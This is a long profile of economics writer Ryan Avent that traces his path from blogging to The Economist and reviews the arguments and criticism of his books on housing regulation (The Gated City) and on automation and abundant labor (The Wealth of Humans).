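# Ryan Avent: economics journalist and author of The Wealth of Humans

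## From economics blogger to editor at The Economist

Ryan Avent is an American economics writer who covered the global economy for The Economist from 2007 to 2023. He started there as a freelance contributor to its economics blog, and his last known post was trade and international economics editor. His books are *The Gated City* (2011), on housing; *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), on automation; and *In Good Faith* (2026), on belief and social order. He now works for Select Equity Group, an investment firm in New York.

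Avent owed part of his audience to The Economist, which has a circulation of about 1.2 million and whose weekly economics column he wrote for some years. The rest came from his choice of subjects, which he tended to take up early. In a 2026 interview, The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581*, he said that his book on robots and jobs had been "a little before its time" and that he rather wished it were coming out now. He also said that many people had since taken up the cause of building more housing, which he had argued for earlier. Fellow economics writers rate him highly. On his literary agent's website, Jonathan Conway's *Ryan Avent*, Tim Harford calls him "one of the sharpest and most intelligent writers around", though an agent's website can be expected to carry only favorable endorsements.

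### Education and first jobs

Avent grew up in the Research Triangle, the area of North Carolina around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill. He told Jeff Wood, host of The Overhead Wire, that its population had grown from under half a million when he was born to close to three million. He came from a small suburban town, and visits to what he called a proper city, with tall buildings and impressive infrastructure, made him wonder how it all worked.

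He took his bachelor's degree at North Carolina State University, according to Talking Biz News, a business journalism news site. He told Wood that in graduate school he studied trade economics, a field in which geography matters a great deal, and wrote a master's thesis on the history of the Research Triangle. He did not name the university. The thesis left him asking why the most successful cities were not the ones adding people and why their house prices were climbing so fast, and both questions run through his later work.

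Before joining The Economist, Avent worked as an industry analyst at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles official figures on employment, pay and prices, and as an associate at an economics consulting firm. He lists both jobs in *About me*, a page from his personal website that has been copied on another site, and says he did not hold all his early jobs at once. The copy alone would be weak evidence, but his agent lists the same two jobs, as does *Ryan Avent*, a speaker's biography from the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London. None of the three sources dates the jobs or names the consulting firm.

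### Blogging in Washington

His first editorial post of any size was as one of two editors-in-chief of DCist, a local news blog about Washington, D.C. In July 2006 he told readers that he was stepping down and going back to London, his "home away from home", to pursue a doctorate in economic history. He wrote that his goal was "to make myself permanently unemployable" so that he could blog full time. Adweek's *Changing Of The Guard* reported the same plan. He probably did not finish the degree, since his later biographies do not mention a doctorate and he was soon writing about Washington again. In August 2007 he told DCist's readers that he had been criticizing the city in his weekly column on neighborhoods and development for "much of the past year".

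DCist's *Ryan Avent* archive page preserves the openings of his column, which show the range of his subjects that summer and autumn. He revisited the public subsidy for the Washington Nationals' baseball stadium, noting that he had known the research on how little new stadiums do for a metropolitan economy. He wrote about gentrification, Fairfax County's drift away from its leafy suburban image, and whether the District was becoming less diverse as white residents moved back in. When a home-furnishings shop in the Brookland neighborhood announced that it was closing, he discussed residents' observation that a low-density area gives a shop few customers. In September 2007 he counted himself among "those of us on the academic side of the development industry", which may refer to his consulting job, though he did not say so.

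He also had his own blog, The Bellows, and revived the name for a newsletter in 2019. In his farewell letter to the newsletter's subscribers, Avent recalled that the blog's readership "soared into the hundreds" after Matthew Yglesias, a far better-known political blogger, linked to it. His record as a journalist at that point, he wrote, consisted of some work for his college newspaper, DCist and the blog. Then the journalist Megan McArdle emailed to ask whether he would like to try out for a slot on Free Exchange, The Economist's economics blog, and he quickly said yes.

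In March 2009, some of Avent's neighbors in Brookland opposed the small area plan, the city's scheme for development there, and feared for the value of their homes. Avent asked in a post whether there might be "a market for NIMBY insurance" (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard"). DCist's tag page *ryan avent* records the proposal. He would collect tiny premiums from people who lived near a possible development and cover any change in the value of their homes relative to homes outside the affected area, keeping the premiums if their fears proved wrong. The comparison would separate the effect of the new building from citywide changes in house prices. Anyone who complained loudly but declined to pay even a small premium would have given some indication of how strong the fear was.

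It is a joke, but it also treats a quarrel as an economist might, by putting a price on it and seeing who will pay. Avent later came to distrust this habit. He told his friend Brink Lindsey (2026), in *Modern faith with Ryan Avent*, that for most of his time in economics he had thought it unserious to explain social problems by anything as fuzzy as culture, and had thought instead about which incentives to adjust.

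### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

In September 2009 Avent argued with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, about whether American regulation favors suburbs or holds them back. Caplan had published an exploratory list of rules that he thought worked against suburbia. Avent called it "truly a remarkable list", which he meant as criticism. Caplan quoted his objections and answered them one at a time.

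Avent first objected that critics of pro-suburban policy mostly dislike the form of building it encourages, whereas Caplan was talking about location. A rule against developing empty land, or government ownership of that land, stops apartment blocks as surely as it stops detached houses. Caplan granted the legal point but replied that most empty land lies in suburbs or in places that could become suburbs, so in practice such rules mainly affect those places. He compared them to a law capping all buildings at ten stories, which would apply everywhere but matter mainly downtown. That seems a fair answer, but it does not address Avent's complaint about form, since rules on empty land can hold back growth at the edge of a city while other rules dictate what gets built there.

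They then disagreed about rules that forbid mixing homes and shops. Caplan had listed these as anti-suburban, and Avent said his mind was "a little blown". Such rules require people in suburbs to build in the standard suburban way, so he thought Caplan was in effect saying that government opposes suburbs because it makes them too much like suburbs. For Caplan, a suburb is essentially a place with low or moderate density and heavy car use. He wrote that replacing one house on his street with a small shopping center would not make the street less suburban. The San Fernando Valley, where he grew up, had plenty of corners with small shopping centers. They disagreed mostly about the meaning of "suburban", and neither man defended the rules.

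The last point, on fuel taxes, involved more economics. A driver who joins a crowded road slows down everyone behind and does not pay for the delay. Avent argued that a tax high enough to cover this cost would make suburban life more efficient but also more expensive, and that there would be less of it, "so long as demand curves slope downward". Caplan answered that the tax would also clear the road, which would make a suburb a better place to live. He imagined Interstate 66 so jammed that the trip from Fairfax, Virginia, into Washington took four hours. Homes in Fairfax would be cheap. Charging people to drive would reduce traffic, and demand for homes there could easily rise, increasing both their price and their number. He also imagined a private highway from Winchester, Virginia, with a 90-mile-an-hour speed limit and tolls that varied through the day to keep traffic moving. Commuters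 would cover the 74 miles to Washington in 49 minutes, and he predicted that many large houses would go up around Winchester even at a toll of $600 a month.

Which effect is larger depends on how bad the traffic is to begin with. On an ordinarily busy road, a charge reduces traffic because some drivers find that it costs them more than the time it saves is worth. The suburb is then less attractive to those drivers, at least until the government spends the revenue on something they value, and Avent's conclusion follows. It may not follow for Caplan's four-hour commute, because a road can clog so badly that it carries fewer cars than it would if some of them stayed away, and a charge there may leave nearly everybody better off. The Winchester example does not really test the claim, because it adds a fast new road, while Avent was talking about a tax on driving in general. Caplan conceded at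 the end that urban economics was not his specialty. He wrote that he would listen if someone like Ed Glaeser, the Harvard urban economist, told him that the rules on his list made little difference in practice, but that he would keep his position for now. Avent published his own account of what building limits cost two years later, in *The Gated City*.

### From freelance to staff

Free Exchange is the name of both The Economist's economics blog and the weekly economics column in the paper, and biographies of Avent do not always distinguish the two. McArdle invited him to try out for the blog, and he became the columnist years after he began writing for it.

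Avent blogged for The Economist before he joined its staff. *Articles by Ryan Avent*, his contributor page at the environmental news site Grist, describes him as a freelance economics writer in Washington who blogs at ryanavent.com and at Free Exchange. In October 2008 DCist introduced him as "economic blogger for The Economist". In an undated post from these years, Ezra Klein, then blogging for The American Prospect, called him "an obvious growth stock" and urged somebody to hire "the extremely talented economics writer Ryan Avent" before somebody else did. Klein probably wrote this before Avent had a staff job. Lindsey, who met Avent about twenty years ago, also remembers him as just a blogger at first, then a freelancer at The Economist, and then a staff writer there for many years.

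Neither Lindsey nor Avent says when or how Avent moved from freelance to staff. Avent describes his start as a tryout for a slot, which suggests how the blog could lead to a job at the paper. Editors could read him at length on the paper's own subjects before deciding whether to hire him permanently. This is an inference from the sequence of events, though, and in his farewell letter Avent says only that the email began "the most unlikely of careers".

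By about 2016 he was an economics correspondent living in London. He was also "the primary contributor" to the Free Exchange blog, according to Porchlight Books' *About Ryan Avent*, a bookseller's biography that accompanied *The Wealth of Humans*. He then became senior editor and economics columnist, the title given in 2 Seas Agency's *Avent, Ryan*. That literary agency biography also places him back in the Washington area, in Arlington, Virginia. As columnist he wrote the Free Exchange column, according to Talking Biz News. The usual figure of six years in that role comes from Avent's own *About me* page. It fits the other dates, since six years as columnist would end in about 2022 if he was still a correspondent when the book appeared in 2016.

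### Dating the last post and the departure

Talking Biz News reported Avent's appointment as trade and international economics editor in an undated item, which said he had been with The Economist for 14 years. Counting from 2007, that puts the appointment in 2021 or 2022. At the end of January 2022, a reviewer of the podcast *Trade Talks* in the libertarian magazine Reason described Soumaya Keynes, one of its hosts, as The Economist's trade and globalization editor. If Avent took over her subject, he did so after that, most likely in 2022. This evidence is weak because the two titles differ, so both journalists could have held their posts at once, and the reviewer could easily have copied an old description.

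The date of his departure is more certain. Avent's farewell letter is also undated, but in it he wrote that he was leaving The Economist that week and that McArdle's email had reached him "nearly 16 years ago". In early 2026, he announced his new book in *And we're back* and told subscribers that nearly three years had passed since his last post. These statements place the letter in 2023, probably in the first half of the year, and the email in 2007. He has covered the global economy since 2007, according to the 2 Seas Agency biography. If he took up the trade post in 2022, he held it for about a year.

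His agent says he was at the paper for 15 years, and Avent told Wood it was about 16. Both figures fit these dates, because he left a few months short of his sixteenth anniversary there.

Other discrepancies come from outdated biographies. The Greek bookseller Bookpath sells *In Good Faith* on a page titled *Avent Ryan*, which describes him as a senior editor and columnist at The Economist who lives in Arlington. He had left the paper about three years before that book came out, and his agent now says he lives in North Carolina. Sources also differ on how many books he has written. Porchlight Books calls *The Wealth of Humans* his first book in the same paragraph that mentions *The Gated City*. In 2026 Avent himself called *In Good Faith* his second book, until Wood brought up *The Gated City*. That work could reasonably be counted as a book or not, because it was a Kindle Single, Amazon's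 format for e-books longer than a magazine article and shorter than an ordinary book.

### Unsigned columns and signed articles

The Economist prints nearly all its articles, including the Free Exchange column, without a byline, so that readers take each one as the view of the paper rather than of a single journalist. Six years of a weekly column would come to about 300 pieces, or fewer if colleagues filled in during holidays, and hardly any of them can safely be attributed to Avent. He probably wrote any given column from his years as columnist, but this isn't certain, and it is unclear how much the editors changed.

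Avent did claim a column as his own on January 10th 2020, when he told subscribers to his newsletter, *The Bellows*, that "this week's column" was a dispatch from the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, the profession's main gathering in the United States, held that year in San Diego. He wrote that the setting was sunny but the subject was not. He titled the post "Atomized".

His signed articles elsewhere are a more reliable guide to his own views. In October 2008 he wrote an opinion piece for DCist on the Purple Line, a proposed transit line through Washington's Maryland suburbs. Officials had ruled out building it as heavy rail, the type that Washington's Metro uses, when Parris Glendening was governor of Maryland. Avent pointed out that oil then cost only $20 a barrel, and that Montgomery and Prince George's counties had almost 150,000 fewer residents than in 2008. Higher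 fuel prices make driving less attractive compared with taking the train, and a larger population means more potential passengers to share a railway's fixed cost.

His post for Grist addressed a long-running debate over whether to limit cars' carbon emissions with fuel-economy rules or a carbon tax. The federal rules, known as CAFE standards, require each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a certain average mileage, while a carbon tax raises the price of burning fuel in old and new cars alike. Economists tend to prefer the tax because it gives owners of old cars a reason to drive less. A mileage standard affects only new cars and, by making each mile cheaper, encourages their owners to drive more. Avent was frustrated that nearly every informed pundit, left and right, thought a carbon tax was an outstanding idea but no one considered it politically feasible. He argued that the choice between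 the two policies was more complicated than people imagined.

He has also published in academic journals, including the *Journal of Economic Geography*, and has written bylined articles for newspapers and magazines such as the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Atlantic.

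## The Gated City: housing limits and lost growth

In *The Gated City*, a Kindle Single of about 90 pages published in 2011, Avent tried to explain why thirty years of technological progress had done so little for American growth, jobs and incomes. He argued that housing costs were driving families out of the country's richest cities, such as San Francisco and Boston. They were moving to the Sunbelt, the fast-growing states of the South and Southwest, where homes were cheap but wages were low. In *Pro–Park Avenue Pamphleteer*, Katherine Mangu-Ward thought the case was strong but the telling "draggy and repetitive".

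### From density to national output

Avent begins with density, the number of people or jobs in a given area. A dense city is a large market, so it can support specialists that a small town cannot. In *The Politician's Incentive Is to Hide Costs*, an interview for Reason, Avent told Peter Suderman that density also gives employers and workers more chances of a good match and brings together people who exchange ideas. Economists call this clustering, and the extra productivity that comes from it, agglomeration. Emily Washington, who reviewed the work for the blog Market Urbanism, cites his example of a Vietnamese chef who loses his job. In a big city the chef can look for another Vietnamese restaurant, but in a small town he will probably end up in a more ordinary kitchen that will not pay extra for what he knows.

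Avent cited a range of 6% to 28% for the rise in productivity when density doubles. In the New Geography article *Urban Densities Exclude Rural Areas*, Wendell Cox, one of Avent's critics, traced the range to three papers. Ciccone and Hall (1996) and Harris and Ioannides (2000) found an effect of 6%, while Davis, Fisher and Whited (2007) found it could be as large as 28%.

Avent argues that productive coastal cities limit their own growth. Many people want to live in them, but land-use regulations such as zoning, height limits and preservation rules keep builders from meeting the demand. Older cities have had more time to accumulate these rules, and they have more old buildings to preserve and more neighbors to object. Avent told Suderman that the median owner-occupied home in San Francisco was worth about five times as much as in Houston. He attributed some of the gap to construction costs,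 but most of it to a "shadow tax" from San Francisco's stricter zoning.

High prices send people to places where they produce less. When Market Urbanism announced the book, a reader asked how a worker gains from wages 50% higher in San Francisco or New York if living there costs 60% more. The worker does not gain, which is why people leave. Someone who moves to the cheaper city gives up a third of their salary but can buy about 7% more with the rest. If pay reflects what people produce, the country loses a third of that person's output, even though the move makes sense for them.

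Cox made much the same objection about living costs in New Geography's *Avent on Cities*. Avent answered on his blog, and Streetsblog San Francisco's *The Indisputable Density Dividend* (2011) quotes his answer at length. A product made in Silicon Valley sells abroad for the same price as a similar one made in Houston, so an exporter cannot pass higher wages on to its customers. Many firms locate elsewhere for that reason. Those that stay must be getting something in return, which Avent thought was higher productivity and knowledge picked up from neighboring firms. This is good reasoning about the firms that stay, but weaker evidence about the firms and workers that left, since they may have left because they had less to gain from those neighbors.

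Many such moves together lower national output. According to Aaron Renn's 2011 review of the book, also titled *The Gated City*, Avent suggested that removing the barriers to density might add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the reform would leave it about 5% to 10% larger after 20 years than it would have been.

How Avent derived the estimate is harder to judge. An otherwise admiring reviewer complained in Smart Cities Dive's *The Gated City* that he gives it in his introduction and never returns to it. The density studies allow a rough check. If doubling density raises productivity by 28%, the average worker's surroundings would have to become about 15% denser for a 5% gain and about 31% denser for a 10% gain. If doubling density raises productivity by 6%, density would have to rise by almost 80% for a 5% gain and more than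 triple for a 10% gain. This check does not refute Avent, because workers might also gain by moving to cities that are productive for other reasons. But the upper end of his estimate looks hard to reach unless density matters about as much as the most favorable study found.

### Why residents resist

Neighbors of a proposed building worry about home values, schools, crime, parking and nuisance. They bear those risks, while much of the benefit goes to people who live elsewhere in the city or cannot yet afford to live there. Avent compared limits on building to a cartel or a union. Insiders can profit from keeping others out, as long as they do not put themselves out of a job. He told Suderman that if Silicon Valley drove away enough workers, innovators might eventually follow them.

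One of his examples is Brookland, the neighborhood in the capital where he had once jokingly offered to sell NIMBY insurance. City planners wanted to allow taller buildings around the Metro station. Some residents feared that the new homes would let poorer people move in, while others feared that fancy condominiums would make the area unaffordable. According to Emily Washington, the two groups worked together and blocked the change.

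Avent's remedies would make it harder for neighbors to refuse new development or give them a share of the gain from agreeing to it. Under a zoning budget, a city that adds a restriction in one place has to loosen the rules somewhere else, so a neighborhood that wants a new height limit has to contend with the neighborhoods that would take the extra building. A city could also spend part of the tax revenue from new development on cutting property taxes nearby or on local amenities such as parks. On the radio program The Takeaway, Avent also suggested that government could build infrastructure that supports higher density, according to The World (2013).

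Emily Washington doubted that the book's proposals were politically possible. If they were, she wrote, market pressure would already have led cities to adopt them. That reasoning would rule out any reform that has not happened yet, but the political difficulty is real, because a city council would have to vote for a zoning budget, and the residents who like the present rules elect the council. In the EconTalk episode *Ryan Avent on Cities, Urban Regulations, and Growth*, Avent discussed policy changes with the host Russ Roberts and, by Washington's account, suggested that the best hope might be for people to become more tolerant of what others do on their own land.

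### Jobs, homes and zoning

David King sympathized with Avent in *Is NIMBYism a problem for density?* (2011) but thought the evidence did not fit the diagnosis. Economists who link density to productivity have measured the density of jobs or firms, and a city can have a dense business district without dense housing. Renn gave the example of the Loop, Chicago's downtown business district, which until fairly recently was nearly all offices. King is right about the evidence, and Cox found the same when he looked up the three papers.

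This weakens the case for apartment towers more than the case for building more homes somewhere in the region, because a firm cannot easily hire people who cannot afford to live within commuting distance. Workers could commute from suburbs that allow more building, but King himself wrote that growth restrictions are similar throughout metropolitan areas.

Cox questioned the role of density itself. Silicon Valley's workers drive to spread-out offices, and the area has far fewer jobs per acre than downtown Phoenix, yet metropolitan San Jose had the highest household incomes of any large American metropolitan area. The studies also use counties or whole metropolitan areas, which are mostly rural land. Riverside-San Bernardino in California included about 26,000 square miles of rural land, against 1,700 for San Francisco. Avent preferred weighted density, which averages over where people live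 instead of over land, so empty desert hardly counts. That better measures what residents experience, but none of the three papers uses it. Silicon Valley's workers may gain more from being near a particular group of employers than from density in general. More homes there would still help, even in buildings of modest height.

King also objected that Avent blamed protesters for the effects of zoning. He cited Anthony Matejczyk's study of Saint Paul, Minnesota, where developers and residents compromised far more often than developers gave up. Palo Alto, one of Avent's main examples, had its own reasons to stop growing. Its housing stock grew by 21% in the 1960s, and in 1970 the city commissioned a report on how to develop 7,500 acres of foothills. The report included an option to build nothing, which looked financially favorable. Meanwhile, the Ramapo court decision had given cities broader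 powers to restrict growth, and Proposition 13, a California ballot measure, then limited property taxes. New residents need schools and police, so a city that could not tax their homes freely did better with offices and shops.

The shortage reduces output by the same amount whether neighbors or officials cause it, so King's history doesn't weaken that part of Avent's argument. But it does create a problem for his tax-sharing plan, which needs new homes to bring in more revenue than they cost to serve. Officials in Palo Alto had reason to expect the opposite. King said cities can and often do buy off opposition, but he thought the incentives of the officials who write the rules were the larger obstacle.

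### Who would gain

Renn supported Avent's goals but thought he had neglected demand. New York and San Francisco are home to finance and high technology, the industries that had made their workers richest over the previous twenty years. Renn argued that no amount of building could have kept up with the money that financial deregulation and the Federal Reserve had sent into New York. Yet he said Houston might be just what Avent wanted, a city with a powerful energy industry and homes cheap enough for other workers. Houston's example suggests that a boom need not make housing scarce where builders can respond, although it also has far more open land than Manhattan.

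Renn's doubts about whether the middle class would benefit are harder to answer. He argued that leading firms in New York and San Francisco employed mostly highly paid people, so cheaper housing might only widen access from the top 1% of earners to the top 2% or 3%. Silicon Valley had lost its factories, and a typical web company needed few staff even if it had many customers. Renn also asked how much of these cities' productivity came from excluding all but high-end work. If much of it did, newcomers would produce less than the average worker there, and Avent's estimate is too high.

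Avent posted a reply to some of these points, which Renn called "definitely worth reading". In the interview with Suderman, Avent accepted that cities with better economies would remain more expensive, because people would keep arriving until rising costs offset the benefits. He expected workers to gain through more jobs and higher real wages, at the expense of homeowners who profit from scarcity. He also said on The Takeaway that new companies would hire others. This is plausible, but it does not show how many of the jobs would go to people on middle incomes. He returned to housing in *The Wealth of Humans*, where he treated it as a limit on how widely people can share in new wealth.

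### The Sunbelt stops building

In 2011 Avent could point to the Sunbelt as the place that still built housing, and he credited Texas's success in creating jobs largely to its willingness to build. That contrast has since faded. The economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko studied the change in *America's Housing Supply Problem* (2025). They calculated that the United States would have 15 million more homes if its housing stock had grown as fast between 2000 and 2020 as in the previous two decades.

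The table gives their figures for four Sunbelt areas and Los Angeles. The last two columns show the share of neighborhoods where the median home price was more than 20% above the estimated cost of producing a typical house, including land and the builder's profit.

| Metropolitan area | Yearly growth in homes, 1970s | 2000s | 2010s | Neighborhoods well above cost, 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
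| Atlanta | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 25% | 32% |
| Dallas | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 11% | 24% |
| Miami | 7.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 21% | 41% |
| Phoenix | 9.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 9% | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 40% | 93% |

Weak demand would have lowered prices along with building. Prices rose instead, so Glaeser and Gyourko conclude that supply has become tighter. Lack of land is an unlikely cause in Phoenix, where the median neighborhood has fewer than 3.5 homes per acre. They think regulation is the most natural explanation because measures of its strictness predict where building stopped responding to high prices, but they do not claim to have proved it. Among the fast-growing areas they examined, Houston and San Antonio largely avoided the slowdown in building. Building did slow in Phoenix, which Renn described as the book's main example of a low-density city, so Avent's contrast with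 the coasts now fits Houston better than Phoenix.

Suderman had asked Avent whether competition between cities would keep zoning in check. Avent doubted it. He thought expensive cities would fill with wealthy households tempted to "pull up the ladder behind them". Glaeser and Gyourko similarly suggest that as places in the Sunbelt become more attractive, richer or better-educated people move in and change how easily builders can get permits. If so, the process Avent described on the coasts has spread, and families who leave the coasts have fewer cheap places to go.

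Regulation does not explain every high price. *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, a research survey by Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), reports that prices in the most expensive cities, including New York, San Francisco and Boston, grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than construction costs between 2000 and 2018, which points to scarce land and strict rules. Elsewhere, it attributes rising prices chiefly to construction costs. Glaeser and Gyourko link perhaps half of the national price increase to these costs, but find that they do not explain most of the rise in Dallas, Miami or Phoenix. Regulation may also raise construction costs by keeping building projects small and therefore less efficient.

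Some coastal cities have begun to build more. In a comment published with Glaeser and Gyourko's paper, Nathaniel Baum-Snow reported that the number of recently built studios and one-bedroom homes in the most expensive central cities rose by 65% between 2014 and 2022. But those cities still had only 565,000 homes less than ten years old in 2022, out of 20.6 million nationwide.

His comment also bears on Avent's remedies. Massachusetts told towns served by Boston's transit system to allow apartment buildings near stations or lose state infrastructure money, and voters in wealthy Milton and Needham rejected the plans anyway. Financial incentives may therefore not win residents' consent, although a cut in their own property taxes might tempt them more than a grant to the town. The votes also suggest that King underrated local opposition. Reform has worked better where a large city or a higher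 level of government makes the decision. Auckland, New Zealand, relaxed zoning on three-quarters of its residential land in 2016, and researchers found more construction and lower prices. In Ontario, a provincial tribunal can overrule local planners, and the number of homes in Toronto's apartment buildings grew by 4.9% a year between 2001 and 2021. A zoning budget could work similarly within one city by making the council weigh each neighborhood's demands against the needs of the rest, but it could not bind neighboring suburbs.

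## The Wealth of Humans: automation and abundant labor

In *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), Avent argued that digital technology was producing more labor than the economy could employ at good wages. He expected displaced workers to find other, mostly badly paid jobs, and thought this supply of cheap labor would give firms less reason to buy machines. Automation and slow productivity growth could therefore occur together.

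Avent had published an early version of the argument under his byline in *The third great wave* (2014), The Economist's special report on technology and the world economy.

### Where the extra labor comes from

Avent traced the abundance of labor to automation, globalization and the rising output of a few highly skilled people. Workers who lose their jobs to machines usually look for new ones, so automation increases competition for the remaining work. Cheap communications let firms spread production across the world, which brought workers in China and India into competition with those in rich countries. In The Economist's report, Avent cited an estimate that the number of jobs outside farming grew by about 1.1 billion between 1980 and 2010, about 900 million of them in developing countries. Technology also lets the most skilled people serve far more customers. One professor with an online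 course might do the work of many lecturers, who then need other jobs.

Economists usually reply that the amount of work is not fixed. When machines make a product cheaper, the people who gain spend the money on other things, and that spending creates jobs. Avent accepted this but pointed out that wages, which are the price of labor, have to adjust before the economy can employ everyone. "To clear a glutted market, prices must fall", he wrote.

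Few displaced workers can afford to refuse low pay. In a March 2017 essay on productivity, quoted in Noahpinion's *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017), Avent wrote that where safety nets are thin, dropping out of the labor force leads to "a life of poverty". People therefore take worse jobs, and unemployment can stay low while wages stagnate. In Social Europe's interview *The Wealth of Humans* (2017), he likewise named very low pay, rather than mass unemployment, as the biggest effect of the digital revolution.

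The pressure also affects people whose jobs no machine can do. Avent expected software to take over some legal and accounting work. The less qualified professionals who lost that work would then push people with fewer skills out of their jobs. Cheaper televisions and computers would make up for some of the lost pay. But Americans spent 43% of their income on housing, health care and education in 2010, up from 38% in 1990, and prices for all three had risen faster than overall prices.

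### Why cheap labor discourages automation

Suppose a machine costs $30,000 a year to own and run and does the work of one warehouse worker. An employer who pays that worker $35,000 saves $5,000 a year by switching to the machine. If displaced workers from other industries bid the wage down to $25,000, switching would instead cost the employer an extra $5,000 a year. The employer therefore keeps the worker, and output per worker does not rise, even though the machine is as good as before.

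Avent gave some evidence for this in The Economist's report. Carmakers in Europe and Japan, where labor is expensive, use many more robots than carmakers in emerging countries. In Britain, high inflation reduced real wages between 2007 and 2013, and employment held up well while productivity did badly. Both cases support the idea that cheap labor slows productivity growth. But British wages fell because of inflation, so the British case does not show that machines made labor cheap.

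For that link Avent relied partly on the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. They found that labor's share of national income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, and they attributed at least half of the fall to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. David Autor and colleagues, whom Noahpinion also quotes, doubted this explanation. If cheaper equipment were the cause, labor's share should have fallen in nearly all firms, but it hardly fell in the average one. Business had moved toward a few dominant "superstar" firms that pay less of their income in wages. The two halves of Avent's case also conflict somewhat, because firms that replace workers with cheap computers are investing in machines, while his argument depends on other firms holding back from such investment.

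Cheap labor also protects jobs only while machines cost more. In the warehouse example, once the machine costs $20,000 a year, even the worker on $25,000 loses the job. When Social Europe's interviewer mentioned that Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, was replacing about 20,000 low-paid Chinese workers with robots, Avent agreed that this was a "race to the bottom that humans are bound to lose". Slow productivity growth would then be a temporary stage in automation, though it could last for years.

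### The productivity objection

Productivity growth was weak when the book appeared, and many economists took this as evidence against rapid automation. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, each remaining worker should have been producing more. In a February 2017 post reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* (2017), the Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman found it "peculiar" to worry about robots taking all the jobs while productivity was stalling. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) adds that American firms were investing much less than one would expect if a technological upheaval were about to happen.

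In a March 2017 essay, Avent answered that low wages make it worthwhile to hire people for work that produces little, and that average productivity falls as such jobs multiply. Cheap labor also makes firms less willing to invest in machines. Workers lose bargaining power, and because they have less to spend, demand is weak across the economy. On this account, a rapid advance in technology would produce low productivity growth and high employment.

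Krugman turned part of this into a simple model in "Robot Geometry", a piece listed in the World Economic Forum's *8 must-read economics stories of the week* (2017). The model has one product, which firms can make mainly with machines or mainly with people. In an invented example, a batch of goods sells for $90. Mechanized firms need two machines and one worker to make a batch in a day, and labor-intensive firms need one machine and two workers. The economy has 90 machines and 90 workers. If competition leaves firms just covering their costs, a worker and a machine each earn $30 a day, and the economy makes 60 batches a day.

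Now suppose an invention lets mechanized firms do without workers. Two machines alone make a $90 batch, so each machine can earn $45. A labor-intensive firm has to pay that much for its one machine, which leaves $45 for its two workers, or $22.50 each. All 90 workers now have jobs in labor-intensive firms, but their pay has fallen by a quarter.

This fits Avent's account so far, except that the economy now makes 67.5 batches a day with the same 90 workers, so productivity has risen by 12.5%. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, raised this objection to Krugman's model of the argument. Faster progress in the mechanized technique lowers wages but speeds up productivity growth. Wage growth and productivity growth can slow together only if the labor-intensive technique stops improving. The underlying problem would then be too little progress in the tools that help people compete with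 machines. Smith also thought the effect on investment would limit itself, because if low wages discourage firms from developing robots, displacement slows and workers "catch a break".

Smith's objection seems right about a long slowdown. Avent's mechanism can delay investment for some years and keep productivity growth below what it would be if displaced workers moved into equally productive jobs. But it does not by itself explain why growth fell below its earlier rate.

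Avent added another argument in *Ok Computer*, an undated newsletter he evidently wrote in late 2019. He imagined that firms could already buy a self-driving truck that handled almost any route. Most would wait, because new trucks are expensive, the old ones still work, and early models have faults. Drivers would lose bargaining power anyway, since their employers could threaten to replace them. The best drivers might leave for other work, and productivity could fall for a while before the new trucks raised it.

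This helps answer the objection about investment, because a machine can hold down wages before anyone buys it. It also makes the theory harder to test, since the theory fits both low investment, if firms are waiting, and high investment, if they have stopped waiting. Wages are a better test. If pay for less-skilled work rose strongly for years while machines that could do the work kept getting cheaper, Avent would have been wrong about abundant labor.

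### The employment trilemma

Avent also doubted that new industries could supply enough good jobs. A reader's detailed summary of the book, also titled *The Wealth of Humans* (Fox, 2017), describes what Avent called an "employment trilemma". A new kind of work will probably have at most two of three features: high pay due to high productivity, resistance to automation, and the potential to employ large numbers of people.

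In one example, factories made solar panels more cheaply, so more households bought them and many people found work as installers. Fitting panels to roofs is hard to automate. But with panels so cheap, labor makes up most of the price of a new system, so higher wages would drive customers away. Makers of handcrafted goods can earn a decent living that no machine threatens, because customers are paying for the slow work. However, few people can afford such goods, so there are few of these jobs. Henry Ford's assembly lines paid well and employed many people, but Ford had broken the work into simple steps, which made it easier to automate later.

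Avent suggested a partial exception to the trilemma, which is a forecast about likely jobs. He told Social Europe that a truck driver who lost his job might do well as a plumber or electrician in a thriving city such as London or Frankfurt. Such work is hard to automate and pays well where customers are rich. But workers need to be able to afford to live nearby, so the housing limits he described in *The Gated City* would also restrict how many people could take these jobs.

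Education would help less than people hoped. In Fox's summary, the best-paid work requires more and more schooling, which many people cannot afford and some may not be able to complete. Those who don't get that schooling compete for lower-paid jobs.

### Social capital and who deserves the gains

Avent argued that when labor is abundant, the scarce resource is social capital, the shared know-how and norms that make a firm or a society productive and that no single member owns. A chapter on company culture applies this idea to firms. A successful company has its own way of taking in and acting on information, and rivals find this harder to copy than a factory or software. The chapter later led Avent to the subject of his third book.

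Employees create and sustain the culture but cannot easily turn it into higher pay. Fox explains that a worker's knowledge of how one firm operates is of little use at another, so threatening to leave gives the worker little bargaining power. If most of the staff left together, they would destroy the culture, but they rarely act together. A chief executive is harder to replace and can bargain for more. Most of the gain goes to the firm's owners.

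This matters for who deserves what. Suppose ten colleagues together produce $2 million a year, and losing any one of them would reduce this by $100,000. Paying each person what the firm would lose without them uses up $1 million. No one can claim the other $1 million as a personal contribution, so ownership and bargaining decide who gets it. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment introducing a Guardian essay by Avent, makes a similar point about highly paid people. If they left, others could probably take their places, and the world would lose only a small part of what they earn.

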